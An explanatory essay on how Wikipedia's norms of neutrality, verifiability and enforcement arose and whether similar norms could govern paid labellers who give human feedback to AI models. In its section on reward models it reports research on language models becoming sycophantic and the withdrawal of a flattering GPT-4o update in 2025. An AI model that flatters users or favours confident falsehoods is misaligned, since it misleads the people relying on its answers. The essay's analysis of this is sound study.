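# Wikipedia's editing norms and the governance of people who label data for AI

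## What are Wikipedia's editing norms, and what is human feedback for AI?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers have been writing since January 2001. Almost anyone can change almost any page without giving a legal name. By late 2026 the English edition held about 7.3 million articles, and some 250,000 accounts had edited it in the previous month. Anyone who changes a page, with or without an account, is an editor. Editors largely developed the standards they work under, which are mainly about citing sources and treating competing views fairly.

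Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay labellers to rate, rank, write or check the examples that train and test a model. These judgments are called human feedback when a company uses them to train a model towards outputs that people rate highly. A company needs much the same conduct from labellers that Wikipedia's editors ask of each other, since a slanted label, like a slanted edit, can affect what readers see. But labellers work for pay, on terms that the company sets, and mostly out of one another's sight. Whether norms like Wikipedia's could take hold among them depends partly on what a norm is and partly on what happens to a label after a labeller gives it.

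### What a norm is

People use the word "norm" for habits, laws and moral convictions, but the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines "social norm" more narrowly in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her definition, a rule of behaviour is a social norm for a population in a given kind of situation if enough people meet two conditions. They know that the rule exists and applies, and they prefer to follow it provided they believe both that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it too (a normative expectation). Some people prefer to follow it only if they also believe that the others may punish or reward them. A norm is therefore a shared standard that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove if they do not.

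The condition after "provided" distinguishes norms from habits. Most people would go on brushing their teeth if they learned that the neighbours had stopped, so toothbrushing is a habit, not a norm. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player who cares only about the money defects whatever the other does, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A player who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation highest and being the lone cooperator lowest, and so cooperates only when expecting the other to do the same. An editor who spends an hour checking a source is in a similar position, because the hour seems worthwhile only if others on the project check sources too.

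A written rule gets its force from an authority that issues it, backs it with formal penalties and can change it by issuing another. A norm depends on people's expectations of each other, and its penalties, if any, range from gossip to ostracism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) includes an argument relevant to any plan to create norms deliberately. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon argues there that no simple way exists to modify a norm on purpose, as one can modify a law.

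A bonus for each accurate label is worth the same to a labeller whether or not their colleagues are careful, while a norm has less influence as soon as colleagues seem to have dropped it. In practice, rules, norms and payment overlap. A rule in a handbook can also be a norm if the people under it expect each other to comply, but a rule can exist without a norm. On Bicchieri's definition, a norm can exist even if no one follows it, because everyone in a group may be willing to work carefully if the others do, but believe that the others don't.

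### How Wikipedia works

Suppose someone adds to the article on a bridge that it opened in 1931, without citing a source. On most pages the change appears at once, and the previous version stays in the article's history, a public list of every version and who made it. Editors who have put the page on their watchlist can be notified of the change. One of them may add a "citation needed" tag or revert the edit, which means restoring the earlier version. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, anyone who wants the date included must then cite a reliable published source that directly supports it. If the two editors disagree about whether a local newsletter is reliable, they discuss it on the article's public talk page. If one of them keeps reverting instead of discussing, other editors will object and may eventually call in an administrator.

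The English Wikipedia has about 820 administrators, experienced editors whom the community has appointed. They can delete pages, lock them against changes and block people from editing, but their opinions on an article's facts count no more than anyone else's. Most sanctions, if we count any penalty for breaking a norm, don't involve administrators, because any editor can revert a change or leave a sharp note on a talk page.

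All this leaves a public trail, which matters for norms because people form empirical expectations mainly by watching others. A newcomer can open any history page and see how other editors behave. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private conduct may outlast actual compliance, since nobody sees the lapses, and then decay very quickly once people learn the scale of the lapses. Labellers usually never see how other labellers choose between two answers, so these choices look more like private conduct than like Wikipedia edits.

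Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines defines a policy as a standard that all editors should normally follow, and a guideline as a set of best practices with more room for exceptions. Ordinary editors write and enforce both, and can edit the policy and guideline pages much like any other. A new policy most commonly records what experienced editors already do, so a policy page often describes an existing norm. This is nearly the reverse of a company drafting a rule and hoping that staff will come to believe in it. Written policies and norms don't match perfectly, however. New editors encounter the page before the practice, and an editor can incur a sanction for violating the spirit of a rule without technically breaking it.

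Four of these standards matter most here. The neutral point of view policy requires articles to represent the significant published views on a subject fairly and in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. The verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check a claim against a reliable published source, so an editor's certainty that it is true is not enough. The no original research policy bars facts and ideas that no reliable source has published. It also bars combining published sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. Under the assume good faith guideline, editors presume that others are not trying to harm the project until there is obvious evidence, such as vandalism, that they are.

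### Two kinds of honesty, two kinds of fairness

"Honest" can mean that someone works in good faith, doing the task they claim to be doing without deceiving anyone about it, or that the content they produce is true and checkable. A fan who adds a wrong date from memory, believing it is right, has worked in good faith but made the article worse. A publicist who hides a connection to the article's subject can still add accurate, well-cited text. Similarly, a labeller can read two answers carefully and pick the false one, while another who clicks without reading will be right about half the time.

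Wikipedia's assume good faith guideline deals with honest intentions, and its verifiability policy with honest content. Verifiability covers only part of the latter, since a reliable source can be wrong. AI researchers mostly use "honesty" to refer to content. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) gives the usual definition of an "honest" model as one that provides accurate information and expresses appropriate uncertainty.

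Fairness can also mean fairness towards views or fairness towards contributors. Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires the first. The second means that people get a hearing, editors are patient with newcomers and similar offences bring similar sanctions. A dozen editors who believe the Earth is flat may be treated courteously on the Earth article's talk page, but the article will still leave out their view, because Wikipedia weights views by their support in published sources and not by how many editors hold them. In AI labelling, fairness towards views concerns whether the finished model favours some outlooks over others, while fairness towards contributors concerns how the company treats the labellers, and a company could do well on either one and fail at the other.

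### From a label to a model's behaviour

Wikipedia editors and labellers contribute to different stages of a model's training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing that includes Wikipedia. (The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, has reported that the bandwidth used by multimedia downloads has risen roughly 50 percent since January 2024, and attributes the rise largely to programs that collect data for uses such as AI training.) Human feedback comes after pre-training, when the model still tends to reproduce whatever patterns the text contained, including harmful ones.

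*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning with human feedback, in four steps. Labellers rank several outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness. If more than one labeller judged the same outputs, the developers combine the judgments. They then use the results to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including those no labeller saw. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

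The usual link between rankings and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write rA and rB for the scores of answers A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. With no gap, it predicts an even split among labellers. With a gap of 1, it predicts that 73% choose A, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single pair of answers, if a share q of labellers chose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(q/(1 − q)), which makes the predicted share equal to q.

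Suppose A is a confident but false answer, and B is a true answer with some hedging. If 60% of labellers prefer A, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of the false answer, since the formula has no term for truth. Such splits do not necessarily mean that any labeller was careless. Lodoen and Orchard report agreement rates of 76% among labellers whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreeing with one another, and 63% at Anthropic.

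The last step can enlarge the gap of 0.41. Developers usually adjust the model to raise its scores while penalising it for drifting from its starting point. In the idealised solution, this multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 1 the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, so a model that began at even odds gives the false answer 60% of the time, matching the labellers' 60–40 split. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 58, and the same model gives the false answer more than 98% of the time. Combining the judgments by majority vote can also exaggerate the lean. As Coyne points out, designers can pass on either a yes-or-no verdict or the percentage. If they pass on the verdict, a 60–40 split looks unanimous in the reward model's training data, and the best-fitting gap for that one pair has no upper limit. Real reward models learn from many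 thousands of pairs at once, which limits such extremes. But it also means that if labellers generally favour a confident tone, the reward model can learn to score the tone itself highly.

There is good evidence that this happens with flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, analysed existing human comparisons and found that an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's own views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become so flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably helped to weaken the main signal that kept flattery in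 check. This is less clear evidence than the 2023 analysis, because the raters were users rather than paid labellers and OpenAI had changed other things at the same time, but it does show the effect reaching a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

A norm of good-faith work would rule out labellers who click without reading, but it would do little about careful labellers who find the confident answer convincing. They would need a norm closer to verifiability, which would expect them to check a claim before rewarding it, and enough time to do so. Labellers would also need to know which role they are answering in. Coyne distinguishes three that developers tend to conflate: extending the designers' own judgment to new cases, giving evidence about what is true or what a community thinks, and exercising some authority as a representative of the public. The same sincere answer can be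 right in one role and wrong in another. A labeller who finds a joke harmless, but knows that company policy forbids it, should mark it as a violation in the first role and may well mark it as acceptable in the third.

Human labels are still widely used in 2026. Coyne calls reinforcement learning with human feedback the dominant method of its kind, and describes growing use of direct preference optimization, which trains on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Companies sometimes show chatbot users two replies and ask which is better. They also pay specialists to write scoring criteria. For HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 physicians helped produce more than 48,000 criteria for judging a model's answers. Developers now use such criteria in training as well as in tests. A second model often does the scoring, and people then check its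 scores. OpenAI, for example, measured how often the HealthBench grading model agreed with physicians.

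## How did Wikipedia's norms of honesty and fairness come about?

Two of Wikipedia's core policies, neutrality and the ban on original research, come from Nupedia, an earlier free online encyclopedia that the entrepreneur Jimmy Wales started in 2000 through his web company, Bomis. Wales hired Larry Sanger, who was finishing a doctorate in philosophy, to run it. Nupedia's articles had to pass a seven-step review by volunteer experts, and only two had done so by the end of 2000, according to Reagle and Koerner's *Wikipedia @ 20* (2020). In January 2001 Sanger and Wales added a wiki, a site whose pages any visitor can change, hoping it would produce drafts for Nupedia. Most of Nupedia's advisory board did not want to be involved with a wiki, so the founders moved it to its own address and called it Wikipedia.

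Sanger's 2005 memoir, *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia*, gives the fullest account of the early rules. It calls for some caution because Sanger wrote it from memory, three years after Bomis laid him off, and he cares about who gets the credit. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, points out that he describes himself both as "merely a grateful employee" and as a co-founder. But he also blames himself for several of the project's problems, which people trying to make themselves look good rarely do.

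### Rules carried over from Nupedia

A neutrality rule lets people who disagree write one article together. Sanger recalls that he and Wales agreed on it almost at once. Some early Nupedians and Tim Shell, one of Wales's business partners, wanted several articles on each topic, each from a different point of view, which would have let opponents avoid agreeing on a common text. Sanger recalls that he and Wales turned this plan down.

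On Wikipedia the rule first appeared as "Avoid bias", on a page of "rules to consider". An editor with a controversial view had three options: leave it out, put it on a linked discussion page, or attribute it to a person or group instead of asserting it as fact. The rule strongly favoured the last. An editor who thought nuclear power too dangerous could not write that it was, but could report that Greenpeace thought so. Wales then started a separate page called "Neutral point of view", and the policy still has that name. (Sanger never liked it, because it implies that neutrality is itself a point of view.)

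Sanger traces the ban on original research to Nupedia, where staff checked the credentials of editors and reviewers. The one person he remembers leaving over the ban was Nupedia's classics editor. So the ban constrained experts before there were many cranks to keep out. It also helps against cranks, because editors can remove a home-made theory of gravity without having to refute it, which few volunteers could do.

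Wikipedia's norms grew out of particular cases. When someone added material that didn't belong in an encyclopedia, Sanger or another editor objected on the article's discussion page, then added an entry to a list called "What Wikipedia is not". Many of the first controversies were about these restrictions. Sanger says he had enough influence at the time to get them generally accepted.

Sanger's influence didn't last. In September 2001 he assured critics that peer pressure would deal with "cranks and partisans". But by 2002, he admits in *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia, Part II*, attempts to enforce neutrality or the research ban usually met resistance. He had no power to punish anyone, and any persistent objector could make a settled policy look unsettled. In October 2002, after he had left, he asked Wales to declare certain policies non-negotiable, and Wales did. The research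 ban was at least two years old when it got its own policy page in December 2003, according to the dates in Heaberlin and DeDeo's *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (2016).

### "Ignore all rules" and rough consensus

The first entry on the page of rules to consider was Sanger's "Ignore all rules". Sanger wrote that anyone whom rules made "nervous and depressed" should ignore them and get on with the work. The empty wiki needed participants more than rules, and nobody yet knew which rules a wiki encyclopedia required. He meant the entry to be humorous and temporary, and later rejected it. By the time The Signpost published *The Sanger memoirs* (2005), he was expressing surprise that some editors took it for the essence of Wikipedia. Editors had also changed its meaning, so that the test for ignoring a rule was whether it prevented them from improving the encyclopedia, not whether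 it made them nervous.

Leniency became a norm in a similar way. At first Wales and Sanger agreed to expel people only in extreme cases, because they were still learning and thought that tolerating all sorts of contributors would help them choose good policies. The next wave of arrivals took this for the way Wikipedia was supposed to work and resisted any change to it. Sanger did want editors to defer to experts writing in their own fields, and in the first months most of them did, but this norm failed and never became policy. He mentioned it often but casually, and wrote it up clearly only after nearly a year. One possible reason it failed is that newcomers could see some editors deferring without learning that anyone thought they *ought* to, and a norm requires people to expect both that others follow it and that others think they should.

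In the first months, a proposal became policy by "rough consensus", which Sanger breaks down into widespread common practice, many vocal defenders and virtually no detractors. After about nine months this test stopped working, because the third condition had become impossible to meet. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will object. If each editor has a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody objects is 82% among 20 editors but less than 1% among 500. Early rules therefore passed much more easily than equally good later ones, and removing them became as hard as adding new ones.

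### Verifiability and living people

Nupedia's staff checked who editors and reviewers were by matching their names and e-mail addresses with a web page, usually an academic one. Wikipedia couldn't do this because it let anyone write under any name, so readers couldn't tell experts from pranksters. Its verifiability policy addresses this problem by shifting the check from the writer to the claim.

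Editors developed the rule over several years, creating a page on citing sources in April 2002, the verifiability policy in August 2003 and a guideline on identifying reliable sources in February 2005. It is unclear who deserves credit for the policy. In Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, Sanger takes responsibility for "aspects" of it, but other people wrote the policy page and got it accepted. The page appeared more than a year after he left, when by his own account he was following the project without taking part.

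The policy on living people followed a public embarrassment. On 26 May 2005 an unregistered editor created an article about John Seigenthaler, an American journalist who had been a friend and aide to Robert Kennedy. It falsely stated that Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Nobody corrected it until September. Seigenthaler wrote an article in *USA Today* calling the page "Internet character assassination". The hoaxer, once identified, admitted it had been a joke.

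The Verifiability policy was already two years old by then, so any editor could have removed the claim, but someone had to notice it first. Editors created the page "Biographies of living persons" on 17 December 2005, less than four months after the correction. Under this policy, editors should remove unsourced contentious claims about living people immediately, whereas a bridge's unsourced opening date can stay for months under a "citation needed" tag. The timing strongly suggests that the Seigenthaler case prompted the page, and nothing in Sanger's account suggests that the founders had planned such a rule.

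### The network of norm pages

These histories cover a handful of rules, while Heaberlin and DeDeo looked at the whole system. Starting from "Assume good faith", they followed links between the pages where editors state, explain and argue about norms, and collected 1,976 pages and 17,235 links. Only 56 of the pages were policies and 113 were guidelines. Most of the rest were essays, which any editor can write and nobody has to follow.

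They measured a page's importance by its centrality, using the same method as PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. Imagine a reader who clicks on links at random and, 15% of the time, jumps to a random page instead. A page's score is the share of time that the reader spends on it:

score(p) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ score(q)/L(q)

N is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. A link from a prominent page counts more than one from an obscure page, and a link from a page with two links counts five times as much as one from an equally prominent page with ten.

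By this measure, neutral point of view ranked first in 2015, followed by verifiability, reliable sources, "What Wikipedia is not" and biographies of living persons. Eleven of the top twenty pages date from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3% as many active editors as at its peak in March 2007. Over half of all policy and guideline pages existed by May 2005. The ranking also barely changed, with a correlation of 0.87 between pages' scores in 2001 and 2015, where 1 would be a perfect match. Heaberlin and DeDeo conclude that Wikipedia has had no "normative revolutions".

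But many old pages remained as obscure as the newest ones, and once Heaberlin and DeDeo allowed for other factors, a page's age predicted almost nothing about its centrality. The number of different people who had edited it was a much better predictor. This could mean that wide participation makes a norm central, or just that prominent pages attract editors. Two of the top five pages date from 2005, so a later rule could still reach the top if it met a serious need.

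The method also makes the past look more stable than it was. It includes only pages that still existed in August 2015, so it misses any norm whose page had been deleted by then. Editors can also change what a page means without changing its title or links, as later happened with neutrality.

Heaberlin and DeDeo compare the core norms to "institutional myths", an idea from a 1977 theory of bureaucracy by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. A "myth" in this sense is a broad, rational-sounding principle that makes an organisation seem legitimate, not a falsehood. For example, a volunteer who deletes a paragraph for neutrality seems to be following procedure rather than arbitrarily removing something they dislike.

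The theory predicts that when such principles conflict, an organisation will mostly let them drift apart instead of reconciling them. Few Wikipedia pages address such conflicts. One that does is the essay "Civil POV pushing", about editors who slant articles while staying polite, and so break the neutrality norm while keeping the civility norm. To test for drift more generally, Heaberlin and DeDeo took random walks of five steps from each core norm, moving at each step to a page that links to the current one. Two norms overlap if their walks tend to end on the same pages. Overlap among the core norms fell as the network grew, and levelled off around 2008.

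I put less weight on this result than on the finding about early pages, partly because some fall in overlap was almost inevitable as the network grew. In a network of a few dozen pages, all the pages are close to each other. A growing encyclopedia might also divide its rules by subject because different editors need different rules. Links also show only which norms editors refer to, so they can't establish whether editors follow them.

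### From writing rules to discussing them

Keegan and Fiesler (2017), in *The Evolution and Consequences of Peer Producing Wikipedia's Rules*, analysed 725,000 revisions to 2,012 pages of rules and discussions about rules on the English Wikipedia. Editors were still making rules more than a decade after the project began, but they revised the rules less and less, gave most of their attention to older ones, and increasingly debated rules instead of rewriting them.

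In *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias*, Hwang and Shaw (2022) repeated part of this analysis with data up to the end of 2020. They found that editors created most rules in years two to six of an edition's life, and that revisions per rule peaked around year five, or about 2006 for the English edition. Revisions then became rarer and smaller.

By the end of 2020, editors of the English-language Wikipedia had made about 266,000 edits to 313 rule pages and nearly 1.1 million to their talk pages, so about four in five of these edits were to talk pages. Some of the discussion there is about what an old rule means in a new case, which can change a norm substantially even if the policy's wording stays the same. A lack of recent edits to a rule page is therefore weak evidence that the norm has stopped developing.

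### Who declares a consensus

Wikipedia's policies are supposed to reflect the consensus of the community. In *Templates and sovereignty*, Jankowski, Celis Bueno and colleagues (2026) studied how 15 rules in the English, Spanish, French, Dutch and Arabic editions became official. A rule page usually has a box at the top that labels it a policy, a guideline or only a proposal. Editors add this box with a short piece of code called a template. The researchers searched 8,040 edits for each time someone added, changed or contested the label.

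For ten of the 15 rules, Jankowski and colleagues found just 35 such moments, involving 32 people in total, or about three per rule. Typically, someone wrote a page, someone added a template, and nobody objected. About half the rules had a settled status within a year of the first edit, often well before editors had settled the content. The researchers conclude that these few editors determined the consensus they claimed to reflect.

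Editors of the English Wikipedia disagreed about whether its page on reliable sources was a guideline. The page's first label stood for 417 days, and then editors changed it nine times in two days. Forty people joined the discussions over those two days. A later survey, also with 40 participants, failed to settle the question. The dispute went on for months and ended soon after Jimmy Wales put the guideline template on the page himself. The Spanish edition handled its disputes more formally. Its editors held a vote on the status of their own reliable sources page, in which 38 people took part. For another rule, they linked the label to the result of the vote so that later readers could see who had decided.

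Even 40 people is a tiny share of an editing population in the tens of thousands, but the rest didn't necessarily disagree. Any editor could have removed a label, and for most of these rules nobody tried, perhaps because the page described what people were already doing. Many editors presumably never saw the page while its status was open, though, so we can infer little from their silence. The researchers also chose only rules that began in 2005 or later, so their findings don't directly cover neutrality, verifiability or the research ban.

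The "policy" label matters because it shapes expectations. A newcomer who sees it at the top of a page will reasonably infer that most editors accept the rule and will disapprove of anyone who breaks it. If enough newcomers infer this, it becomes true. Three people who put the template on a page can therefore help create the agreement they claimed already existed.

### The crowd or the founders?

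One account is that the norms emerged from the crowd, as editors tried things, kept what worked and wrote it down. The other is that a few people designed the norms early on and those who joined later inherited them.

If "a few early people" means Wales and Sanger, the second account explains neutrality and the research ban well but explains much else poorly. Sanger failed to establish deference to experts, and two of his temporary measures became traditions against his wishes. He had also left before editors created about 15 of the 20 most central pages, including "Assume good faith", though the page dates somewhat exaggerate how much came after him, since a rule can be older than its page. Wales stayed and could settle questions that nobody else could, as he did in 2002 and again over reliable sources, but two interventions don't amount to designing a system of this size.

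Nearly 47,000 people edited the English edition's rule pages up to 2020, which supports the crowd account, but most of them arrived after the main rules were in place. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, Shaw and Hill found support in open collaborative projects for the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law", that even democratic organisations end up under the control of a few. If the same is true of Wikipedia's rule-making, a few people could be making the decisions even though many contribute.

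The crowd of volunteer editors probably mattered more as a filter for rules than as a source of them. Under rough consensus, a proposal needed widespread practice behind it, so the early editors could defeat a rule by not following it. The account that fits best is that an early minority, much larger than the two founders but only a few per cent of the eventual community, proposed rules and kept the ones they were willing to practise. Deliberate design therefore played a part, and most later editors inherited the results.

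It is less clear why later editors accepted the early rules. Heaberlin and DeDeo suggest that the rules may have worked well, that people may have joined because they already agreed with them, or that dissenters may have found it easier to reinterpret a rule than to replace it. Page histories aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Sanger favours the second, arguing that online communities fix their cultures early and then resist change because their members are self-selecting. If he is right, Wikipedia's editors uphold its rules partly because people who agreed with the rules were more likely to join. A company that gave the same rules to labellers it had already hired would lack this self-selection.

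## What makes editors follow the norms?

Self-selection can't fully explain why editors follow the norms, because almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, including people who have never heard of its norms and people who enjoy breaking them. Suppose someone who enjoys breaking them edits the article on the bridge to say, without a source, that its engineer took bribes.

### One bad edit

The first check is usually automatic. Bots, programs that edit with little or no human help, scan new changes as they arrive. An administrator known as Tawker wrote the first vandal-fighting bot in 2006 to stop a group that was adding the cartoon character Squidward to articles across the site. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that its most prolific successor, ClueBot NG, was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month by 2012, half of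 them within five seconds. But the bot catches only crude vandalism, and a plausible sentence about bribes would probably get past it.

The sentence may then reach a patroller, a volunteer who watches recent changes. Some patrollers use Huggle, a program that queues suspicious edits and lets them approve or revert each one with a single click. The patroller reverts the edit, gives a reason in a short summary that may link to a policy, and leaves a prewritten warning on the editor's talk page. The first warning is usually mild and allows for an honest mistake. If the editor carries on, the warnings get sterner, and the last one threatens a block. The patroller can then report the editor on a noticeboard, a public page where administrators take such requests. An administrator may block the editor for as little as a few hours or indefinitely. Blocked editors can usually still use their own talk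 page to ask a different administrator to review the block.

Disputes between established editors go through a slower process. Either side can ask other editors to comment, and the hardest cases go to the Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers. The committee rules on how editors behaved, not on the facts in the article. Grisel (2023) argues in *Canceling Disputes* that both the merits of the case and the editors' social capital, roughly their standing and connections, affect how the committee resolves a dispute.

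Nearly every step in enforcing Wikipedia's norms leaves a public record with a reason attached, though the arbitrators deliberate in private and some editors revert without explanation. Anyone who reads the warnings and the block log can learn what other editors disapprove of, as well as what they do. When a company quietly stops sending work to a careless labeller, the other labellers learn nothing from it.

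### Citing a policy

Wikipedia editors often justify their positions by linking to a policy. An editor who types "WP:V" on a talk page is citing the verifiability policy, and so claiming the community's backing for what would otherwise be one person's opinion. Beschastnikh, Kriplean and McDonald, in *Wikipedian Self-Governance in Action*, extracted such links from the English edition's talk pages up to November 2006. In one dispute they reproduce, two editors disagree about whether a video clip counts as a source. The first quotes the verifiability policy's rule on who must supply a source. The second replies that the clip is a sufficient source and that the burden is on the first to add more. They disagree about what the policy requires, but neither questions the policy itself.

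Links to policies were growing faster than talk-page edits as a whole, and ordinary registered editors had overtaken administrators in the total number of links they posted. People citing a policy for the first time tended to choose the most popular ones, presumably because they had seen others cite them.

Such a link is good evidence of a norm, since the editor expects other people to take the policy seriously. But like the links between norm pages, it doesn't show that people comply. Editors also cite policies to win control of an article, and some rules seem to get little use. *The Role of Offline Ties in Online Communities* (Schwitter, 2022) describes a 2010 study in which Christopher Goldspink found that editors rarely invoked Wikipedia's etiquette rules in discussions, and that the rules had little effect on the tone. This may be because people in an argument seldom agree about who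 is being rude, whereas a missing source is easy to point out and fix.

Editors may be more likely to follow a rule with a precise limit. Under the three-revert rule, nobody may revert more than three times on the same page within 24 hours. Beschastnikh and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Luciana Buriol and colleagues, who found that reverts fell by half in the months after the rule came in. Something else could have caused the drop, but the rule is unusually easy to check, since anyone can count the reverts in a page's history.

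### Why would anyone enforce a norm?

This enforcement takes time and can provoke retaliation. The patroller who removes the claim about bribes may get insulted for it, and shares the benefit of a better article with many other people. Each editor would therefore do best to leave the job to someone else. Social scientists call people who enjoy a shared good without contributing to it free riders. Complying with a norm already raises a free-rider problem, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and enforcing the norm raises another, because everyone would like the others to do the punishing. The sociologist James Coleman called this the second-order free-rider problem.

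*Social Structure and Mechanisms of Collective Production* (Gorbatâi, 2012) uses an example with three people to show why a norm might not be enforced. A can gain $30 by breaking a norm, which would cost B and C $30 each. B could deter A with a $35 penalty, but imposing it would cost B $35. B loses less by putting up with the violation, so A goes ahead. Coleman's answer to this problem, published in 1990, was that other people reward the punisher.

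C might pay B to act. But if a reward worth $40 to B also costs C $40, C would rather lose the $30. Coleman pointed out that some rewards are worth far more to the recipient than they cost the giver. Thanks, esteem or a returned favour might cost C $20 and be worth $40 to B. C then spends $20 to avoid losing $30, and B comes out $5 ahead. A follows the norm because breaking it would cost $35 for a gain of $30.

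This works only if C knows B. Otherwise C may never hear what B did, or may have no way to reward B for it. Coleman therefore expected more punishment, and so fewer violations, in dense networks, where a person's contacts also know each other. In a large group, C could still leave it to someone else to thank B, so the reward has to be easy enough to give that people don't mind.

### Testing Coleman's answer on Wikipedia

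Sociologists had often observed that members of close-knit groups, such as diamond traders, rarely violate the group's norms. But people who depend heavily on each other have reason both to behave well and to form close ties, so the ties might not cause the good behaviour. Mikołaj Piskorski and Andreea Gorbatâi realised that Wikipedia's records would let them observe violations, punishments and rewards separately, month by month.

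The researchers chose to study the norm that editors shouldn't simply revert each other's good-faith work. They counted a revert as a violation unless it removed obvious vandalism. If a third editor restored the work, which is called a counter-revert here, they counted that as a punishment of whoever had made the first revert. They also counted it as a reward for the editor whose work was restored if that editor had previously made counter-reverts for others. One editor they interviewed described returning such favours, and said of the people who had stepped in that "they are kinda looking out for me".

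They treated two editors as connected if both had worked in the same month on an article with fewer than 25 registered editors. For an editor with k such contacts,

density = (pairs of contacts who are connected to each other) / (k(k − 1)/2)

Someone with four contacts has six possible pairs. If three of those pairs have also worked together, the density is 0.5.

Gorbatâi reports results for about 30,000 editors of the English Wikipedia in 2005, each with at least 25 edits. Compared with editors at density 0, editors at density 1 reverted other people's work 19–34% less often the following month, depending on what else the model controlled for. Their own work was also 11–24% less likely to be reverted. Most editors differ far less than that in density. Editors whose density was one standard deviation (0.26) higher reverted other people's work about 5–10% less often.

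The evidence on punishment is weaker. Editors in dense networks made more counter-reverts only on behalf of people who had defended others, by 16–19% across the full range of density. Gorbatâi interprets this as selective rewarding, which fits the last step of Coleman's account. But the account also requires people in dense networks to punish more, and these editors didn't make more counter-reverts in general. They did benefit from more punishment, since other editors restored their work more often.

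Enforcement also affected whether editors stayed. The odds that an editor would contribute the next month rose by about 8% each time a third party restored their work and fell by about 10% each time they had to restore it themselves. A revert that nobody reversed made no clear difference. Being defended by a stranger seems to matter more than being reverted, although editors whom others defend may also be making better edits.

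These results don't establish that network density was the cause. The researchers checked their main results with models that compare each editor with the same editor in other months, which rules out fixed traits such as a calm temperament, but not changes in circumstances. An editor who moves from articles on ferns to articles on an election will probably have a sparser network and get into more fights, even if the sparser network doesn't cause the fights.

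Density could also result from good relations. An editor might introduce two acquaintances, who then leave that editor's work alone out of gratitude. Gorbatâi considers this unlikely because the acquaintances would have to work together on an article that the editor had no part in. But only a stricter version of the density measure requires that, and its results, though in the same direction, were often less statistically certain. Piskorski and Gorbatâi (2017) again concluded in the journal article, *Testing Coleman's Social-Norm Enforcement Mechanism*, that the data support Coleman, this time counting only unexplained reverts.

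### A second test, with the roles reversed

Schwitter objected that this definition often identifies the wrong person as the violator. Many edits that aren't vandalism still break the rules, for example by adding an opinion or leaving out a source. An editor who reverts one of these is enforcing a norm, even if they forget to say why. In her test on the German Wikipedia, she therefore treated the reverted edit as the violation, the revert as the punishment, and whoever had made the previous edit as the victim. For rewards, she used the "thank" button, which registered editors have had since 2013.

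Her data cover about 33,000 editors in 2015, again with at least 25 edits each. This is how the two tests compare on what Coleman's account predicts for editors in dense online networks:

| Prediction for editors in dense networks | English edition, 2005 | German edition, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| They break the norm less | Yes | No clear effect |
| Others break it against them less | Yes | No, more often |
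| They punish violators more | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Others punish on their behalf more | Yes | Yes |
| They reward punishers more | Yes | No, less often |
| They get more rewards for punishing | Yes | No clear effect |

Schwitter also measured density among people who had met in person at Wikipedia meetups, and the results didn't support Coleman's argument either. Editors who went to meetups committed and suffered fewer violations than those who didn't, but how densely connected they were made no clear difference. Only about 5% of her observations involved anyone who had been to a meetup, and those who go may already be unusually dedicated.

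The only prediction that the German data supported may be an artefact of how Schwitter measured violations. She could detect a violation only if someone had reverted it, so the punishments she counted on an editor's behalf are a subset of the violations she counted against that editor, and the two counts tend to rise together. The same limitation weakens her evidence against Coleman. If people in dense networks are better at spotting bad edits, they will revert more of them, and her measure will record more violations where enforcement is strongest.

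Schwitter doesn't claim to have refuted the English results, since the German edition is known for its harsher tone and its emphasis on article quality. But the mechanism appears under one reasonable definition and mostly disappears under another, which makes it a weak basis for designing a community. Neither test found that people in dense networks do more of the punishing, the behaviour Coleman most needed to explain.

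### When punishing is cheap

Editors may need less reward than Coleman supposed, because enforcing norms on Wikipedia takes so little effort. In the three-person example, B needs C's reward only because stopping A costs $35 and the violation costs B $30. If stopping A cost $1, B would do it without a reward. A revert takes one click, and it both repairs the article and rebukes the offender, so anyone who cares about the article has a reason to make it.

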